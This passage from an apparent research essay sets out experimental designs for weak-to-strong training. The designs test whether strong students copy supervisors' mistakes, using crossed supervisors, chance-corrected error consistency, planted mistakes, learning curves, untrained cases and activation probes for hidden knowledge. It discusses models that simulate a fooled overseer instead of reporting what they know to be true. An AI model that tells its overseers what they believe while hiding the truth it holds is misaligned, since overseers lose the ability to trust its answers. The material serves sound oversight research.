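| Equal accuracy | The ensemble's student copies less than the single supervisor's | Both copy equally, given enough labels | Either may copy more |
| Planted errors | Few survive in a form simple enough to learn | The student learns whatever survives, given enough labels | Simple rules get through, while random mistakes do not |
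| Learning curves | Copying stays low at realistic scales | Copying returns with more data or a larger student | Copying returns only for learnable mistakes |
| New cases | The student answers correctly if it knows the answer | It gives the supervisor's wrong answer | It errs where a pattern from training extends to the new cases |
| Internal evidence | The supervisor's answer becomes harder to read from the student's activations | It stays easy to read | It is easy to read only for mistakes the student has learned |

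### Crossed supervisors

Suppose supervisors A and B are equally accurate but make different mistakes. One copy of a pretrained model learns from A's labels, and another copy learns from B's. On the items that A got wrong, A's student gives A's wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 25% for B's student and 20% for the control.

The control's 20% are mistakes the model would probably make without any flawed labels. B's student adds 5 points, which seem to come from learning from either supervisor. The remaining 35 points are specific to A.

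The 5 points may reflect mistakes that A and B share. If B makes the same mistake as A on a tenth of these items, and B's student repeats 70% of those mistakes but gives A's answer on only 20% of the other items, then it gives A's answer on 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25% of the items overall. Comparing the students only on items that B got right would remove this overlap.

Now the researchers replace A with an ensemble, and B with a second ensemble that is equally accurate but has no members in common with the first. The supervisor-specific part could fall to 5 points in two very different ways, or not fall at all:

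| Share of the first supervisor's mistakes | Single supervisors | Ensembles: less copying | Ensembles: both students copy the same mistakes | Ensembles: no fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated by its own student | 60% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Repeated by the other student | 25% | 25% | 55% | 25% |
| Repeated by the control | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Supervisor-specific part, in points | 35 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
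| Part common to both students, in points | 5 | 5 | 35 | 5 |

A fall in the specific part to 5 points is good news only if the student's own rate falls too. If that rate drops to 30%, the student has learned very little that is peculiar to its ensemble. But if both students repeat most of the first ensemble's mistakes, the specific part has shrunk only because the two ensembles have become more alike, which is a real possibility given how many mistakes language models share.

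If the specific part stays at 35 points, the student imitates the ensemble as closely as it imitated a single supervisor, but it may still copy fewer mistakes in total. For example, if ensembling cuts the supervisor's mistakes from 20% of items to 10%, the supervisor-specific errors that the student copies fall from 7% of items to 3.5%.

Even if the fall is genuine, the ensemble may have made the student less likely to copy a given mistake, or it may have removed the mistakes that students copy most readily. Researchers can distinguish the two by looking at the mistakes that A and the ensemble share. If A's student already repeated only 30% of those, the ensemble changed which mistakes were in the labels but not how likely the student was to copy them.

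The closest published example is from particle physics. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small models to recognise sprays of particles from top quarks. They paired each of six supervisors with each of five students. In all 30 pairs, the student repeated more of its supervisor's false alarms than the same model did when trained without a supervisor. When two supervisors disagreed about a spray that did not come from a top quark, a student was more likely to raise a false alarm if its own supervisor had done so.

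Copying did little harm here, because learning from a supervisor removed many more false alarms than it added. But the students were smaller than their supervisors and also learned from correct labels, so the result may not carry over to weak-to-strong training. Each of the 30 pairs also used a single supervisor rather than an ensemble.

The choice of second supervisor also matters. *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema, 2020) used an LSTM, an older type of language model, to supervise a Transformer, the type behind today's chatbots. The student's mistakes came to resemble those of its supervisor and those of another LSTM that had no part in its training. If A is an LSTM and B is a Transformer, mistakes typical of LSTMs will therefore look specific to A. Researchers should compare A with both a supervisor of the same type and one of a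 different type.

Crossing model families can also show whether a student learned a mistake from an AI assistant or would have made it anyway. Researchers can have a model from each of two families assist the same weak supervisor, then train a student from each family on each resulting set of labels. If a student makes a mistake only after training on the labels that contain it, it probably learned the mistake from them. If it makes the mistake after training on either set, the mistake more likely comes from its own model family.

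Models from different companies share many wrong answers, so choosing an assistant from another company does not guarantee that it is unrelated to the student. Before training, researchers should count how many of the assistant's mistakes the student's base model already makes. This count also includes misconceptions that the control would lose when trained on correct labels.

### Correcting for chance and counting enough mistakes

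Error consistency corrects for the agreement that two accurate models reach by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), who introduced the measure in *Beyond accuracy*, start with how often two models are right together or wrong together. If their accuracies are *s* and *t*, independent models would do this on a share st + (1 − s)(1 − t) of items. Then

**κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)**

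Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain what κ measures. Imagine a student that is right or wrong along with its supervisor with probability *p*, and otherwise answers independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals *p*. Even if they are not, *p* follows from two error rates:

p = student's error rate where the supervisor is wrong − student's error rate where the supervisor is right

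The independent answers add the same amount to both rates, so subtracting one rate from the other removes that amount. In the first hypothetical example of a strengthened supervisor, *p* rises from 0.67 − 0.07 = 0.60 to 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

When the student and supervisor differ in accuracy, the maximum possible κ is below 1. A student at 90% and a supervisor at 60% can be right or wrong together on at most 70% of items, compared with 58% by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.12/0.42 = 0.29. Raising the supervisor's accuracy to 75% increases that maximum to 0.50. Strengthening a supervisor could therefore raise κ just by bringing its accuracy closer to the student's. Klein and colleagues recommend that the reference model be right on exactly half of the items, because κ then equals *p* whatever the student's accuracy. Researchers can do this by sampling equal numbers of items that the supervisor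 got right and wrong.

With more than two options, κ counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues correct this with CAPA, a measure that counts agreement only when the models choose the same option. If two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, the chance agreement under CAPA is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52%. CAPA can also use the models' probabilities, so that two models with nearly even probabilities don't count as completely disagreeing when their top choices differ.

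None of these corrections distinguishes copying from difficulty that both models share. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, none of which had learned from another in the experiment. If the models were equally accurate, that correlation would give a κ of 0.39. Chance-corrected agreement doesn't measure imitation on its own, but it is useful for comparing a student with its own supervisor, with the other supervisor and with the control.

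The tests also need a large number of supervisor mistakes. A supervisor that is wrong on 20% of 2,000 test items makes 400 mistakes, which gives the 35-point difference a margin of error of about 6 points. If an ensemble halves the number of mistakes to 200, a 5-point difference has a margin of about 9 points, so the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 2,400 mistakes, or 24,000 items at a 10% error rate. These figures assume the students' answers are independent. A paired comparison on the same items would probably need fewer mistakes.

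Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in κ by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing items at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ each time. Even with 400 items, the range containing 95% of the results is about 0.2 wide. Resampling items also misses differences between training runs, so researchers need to train several students on each set of labels.

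### An ensemble and a single supervisor with equal accuracy

An ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than its members, and different ones. To isolate the effect of the different mistakes, researchers can compare the ensemble with a single stronger model that is as accurate as the ensemble's vote. Equalising accuracy by adding random mistakes to the ensemble's labels would artificially lower its copying rate, because students largely ignore random mistakes. Both supervisors should give plain answers instead of probabilities, because averaging makes an ensemble's probabilities less extreme, which may itself reduce copying.

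Two artificial sets of labels with the same accuracy would provide reference points for the result. One would contain random mistakes and the other would contain mistakes on the longest prompts, as in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. Suppose students copy 5% of the random mistakes and 80% of the mistakes on long prompts. If they copy 70% of the single supervisor's mistakes and 65% of the ensemble's, both supervisors make mistakes that students learn easily, and combining the ensemble's members has helped little.

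Even if the ensemble matches the other supervisor's overall accuracy, it may do better on easy items and worse on hard ones, or its mistakes may overlap more with those the student would make anyway. Researchers should therefore match the two supervisors' accuracy within each category of item, and compare them only on mistakes that the control avoids. A difference in copying would then show that the structure of the errors matters, but not which part of it. Li and Cai's examples suggest that the result could also reverse with a student that represents the items differently.

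Agarwal and colleagues incidentally made this kind of comparison. They combined three training runs of one model into an ensemble that ranked particle sprays as well as a single pretrained model did. Students of the two supervisors performed about equally well, so combining models had no obvious benefit beyond making the supervisor stronger. But three runs of the same model are a weak test of diversity, and equal performance doesn't mean the students copied the same number of mistakes.

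### Planting mistakes that researchers can trace

Natural mistakes are hard to trace because several models may make them independently. Researchers can instead plant mistakes in a supervisor, for example on every prompt above a certain length, on long prompts that also contain a negation, and on a random selection of items. Each kind of mistake should affect the same number of items, so that they differ only in complexity.

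*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides 12 datasets with such rules. In one, the flawed rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another, it accepts a book's author if the first name is right. Models had difficulty learning some of these rules, including the one about authors. A rule that looks simple to a person may be hard for a model, so researchers should measure how quickly a student learns each rule directly.

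Where to plant a mistake depends on how the developer strengthens the supervisor:

- For voting, researchers can plant it in one, three or all of five supervisors. A vote should remove most of the mistakes planted in one supervisor and almost none of those planted in three.
- For AI assistance, they can plant it in the supervisor, to see whether the assistant corrects it, or in the assistant, to see whether the supervisor accepts it.
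- For bootstrapping, they can plant one mistake in the first model and a different one in an intermediate model, and look for both in every later model.

For each rule, the experiment then compares how often the strengthened supervisor still follows it with how often the student does. Suppose a rule applies to 1,000 items and the supervisor still follows it on 250, so a quarter of the planted mistakes have survived. If the student follows the rule on 200 of 1,000 comparable new items, it has picked up most of what survived. If it follows the rule on 600, it has extended the mistake to cases the supervisor would have labelled correctly.

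In *ErrOPD* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues planted mistakes in single supervisors and found that the training method can affect whether the mistakes spread to students. They taught the supervisors, which were language models, to end a list one item early about 20% of the time, a mistake the students almost never made. They then trained the students by on-policy distillation, in which each student writes its own answers and the supervisor's probabilities guide the training at every word.

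The training objective has two versions. Forward KL moves the student towards the supervisor's own choice at each point. Reverse KL adjusts the probability of the words the student produces, depending on how much more or less likely the supervisor is to produce them. Reverse KL therefore gives little push towards ending the list early to a student that almost never does so. For a supervisor that makes this mistake 20% of the time and a student that makes it 0.07% of the time, Li and colleagues calculate an initial push of about 0.4 with forward KL and 0.008 with reverse KL. Within 42 training steps, the student's error rate rose by 13 to 23 percentage points on average with forward KL, but by less than 0.05 points with reverse KL.

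A strengthened supervisor could appear safe only because the researchers chose reverse KL. Each comparison should therefore use the same training method for every student, and preferably be repeated with other methods.

Students can also pick up a rare mistake along with a useful correction. Li and colleagues trained a student that often ran past the end of the list. Reverse-KL training with a supervisor that had a planted mistake stopped this, but the student then ended 9% of its lists one item early, which it had never done before. Training with a supervisor without the planted mistake also stopped the overruns, and caused almost no early endings. An ensemble or an AI assistant that corrects many of a student's faults could also pass on a rare mistake it still makes.

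The usual test, which looks only at a student's most likely output, can miss imitated errors. The Qwen3 students' lists looked nearly perfect on this test, but when the researchers sampled from the students' probabilities, the same students made the planted mistake at their supervisor's rate. Experiments should therefore sample several answers to each item.

### Whether more training brings copying back

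Suppose an ensemble's student copies very little after 50,000 labels. By the earlier calculation, it might not start to simulate a vote of five annotators until about 157,000. If so, researchers who stopped at 50,000 would wrongly conclude that voting prevents imitation, when continuing to 500,000 would have shown that voting only delays it.

To tell whether a more accurate supervisor prevents copying or only delays it, researchers should independently vary the number of labelled items, the number of training steps and the size of the student. They should plot the copying rate against the number of mistakes the student has seen as well as the number of labels, because an accurate supervisor shows the student fewer mistakes per label. Planted rules would also let them estimate roughly how many bits each mistake takes to learn. If, after 20,000 labels, a student starts to follow a rule that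 affects 2% of them, the estimate is about 20,000 × 0.14 = 2,800 bits, where 0.14 is the binary entropy of 2%.

Li and colleagues' experiments show why this test needs long training and several runs. After 42 steps, reverse KL seemed to have blocked the planted mistake. After 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students made it as often as their supervisor, while the other five hardly made it at all. Averaging the eight would wrongly suggest that each had slowly picked up the mistake. Students that started out making the mistake on only 0.11% of samples reached at least half the supervisor's rate within 42 steps.

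Training a student for more steps on the same items can lead it to memorise individual labels, so researchers should count mistakes only on unseen items. They should also report results both at the point where a developer would normally stop training and after convergence. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists early stopping among the existing explanations of why students beat their supervisors. If early stopping is the whole explanation, students trained to convergence should go back to copying their supervisors' errors.

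The effect of student size is harder to interpret. A very small student may copy little because it can't fit its supervisor's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues' smallest Transformer, with about a thousand parameters, matched its supervisor's predictions no better after training on them than without that training. Larger students can match their supervisors more closely, but they may also be more accurate on their own. Xu and colleagues show that, for squared error, making the student larger can bring its predictions to the average of the supervisors that could have produced that student, which favours students that beat their supervisors. Each size therefore needs its own correct-label control. A falling copying rate means less imitation only if it falls faster than the rate at which the control makes the same mistakes.

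### Cases missing from training

In the vault example from Christiano and colleagues, a model that reports the truth and one that simulates a person give different answers only when a thief fools the person in a way that never occurred in training. Researchers can build a harmless version of this situation.

Suppose a person answers questions about company reports with an AI assistant that can read text but not tables. The student is trained only on questions about the text, which the assisted person nearly always gets right. Researchers then test the student on questions whose answers are in tables, where the assisted person usually repeats an outdated figure from the text. A student that can read tables will give the right answer if it reports what it represents as true, and the outdated figure if it simulates the assisted person.

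A student that answers correctly has passed only if it could have predicted the supervisor's mistake. The training questions may not have revealed that the assistant can't read tables. To check, the researchers can train another copy of the model on the same questions and labels, but ask it to predict what the assisted person would answer. If this copy predicts half of the wrong answers about tables and the student gives only a tenth of them, the student could have simulated its supervisor but did not. If the copy also predicts only a tenth, the test is inconclusive, and the researchers would need to tell the model more about the supervisor or choose a failure that it can predict.

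Students can also do badly on new cases without simulating anyone. Burns and colleagues trained chess models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. On hard puzzles, these models did about as well as before the training, or slightly worse. Liu and colleagues found that a change in the mix of cases can also shrink a student's gains. Researchers should therefore train the control on correct labels for the same restricted set of questions, and count only answers that match the supervisor's specific mistake. In the example, any other wrong figure would suggest that the student can't read the table.

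### Looking for the true answer inside the student

A student may represent the right answer even when it gives its supervisor's wrong one. Researchers can look for both answers with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They would train one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the supervisor's, then test both on new items that the supervisor got wrong.

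Mallen and colleagues developed this approach with "quirky" models. They fine-tuned language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, where the models' answers were often wrong.

The best probes usually tracked the truth instead of the models' answers. The measure was how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one in a random pair. On hard questions, a probe that tracked Bob's flawed rule did this 53% of the time, compared with 87% for one trained on the truth. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions reached 79% on Bob's hard ones, which closed about 75% of the gap between those two figures. On questions no harder than the ones used to train it, the probe closed 89% of the equivalent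 gap.

These models may have been unusually easy to probe, because Alice's prompts continued to reward them for representing the correct answers. A weak-to-strong student is trained only on its supervisor's labels, which give no such reward for keeping the correct answer separate. Probes also recovered less of the gap when the researchers adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones (69% instead of 76% for the best method).

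Probes are ambiguous in the same way as students, because the true answer and the model's output coincide on Alice's prompts and a probe could learn to read either. On Bob's prompts, probes on the middle layers mostly still tracked the truth, but some on later layers followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe reached 95% of its best performance above chance. Researchers testing a strengthened supervisor should fix such a rule in advance, or they could choose whichever layer supports their view.

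Researchers also need to know what a probe could have read from the student before it learned from any supervisor. If a supervisor is wrong on every long prompt, a probe may predict its mistakes from prompt length, which the base model already represents. Running the same probes on the base model and the correct-label control would show whether training on the supervisor's labels added anything. *MechELK* (2026), a later method tested partly on quirky models, also measures how often it reports hidden knowledge where there is none. Checking for these false reports is particularly important with an ensemble, because its few remaining mistakes may be on items where the student doesn't know the answer either.

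A probe may read the supervisor's answer perfectly from the student's activations even if the student doesn't use that information. To test whether it does, researchers can change the activations along the direction the probe identified and see whether the student's answers change. Mallen and colleagues found that the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones affected their models' output far more than the directions found by standard classifiers. Suppose that removing the direction for a strengthened supervisor's answer made the student answer correctly on questions the supervisor got wrong, and left its other answers unchanged. That would be strong evidence that the student had been simulating its supervisor on those questions.
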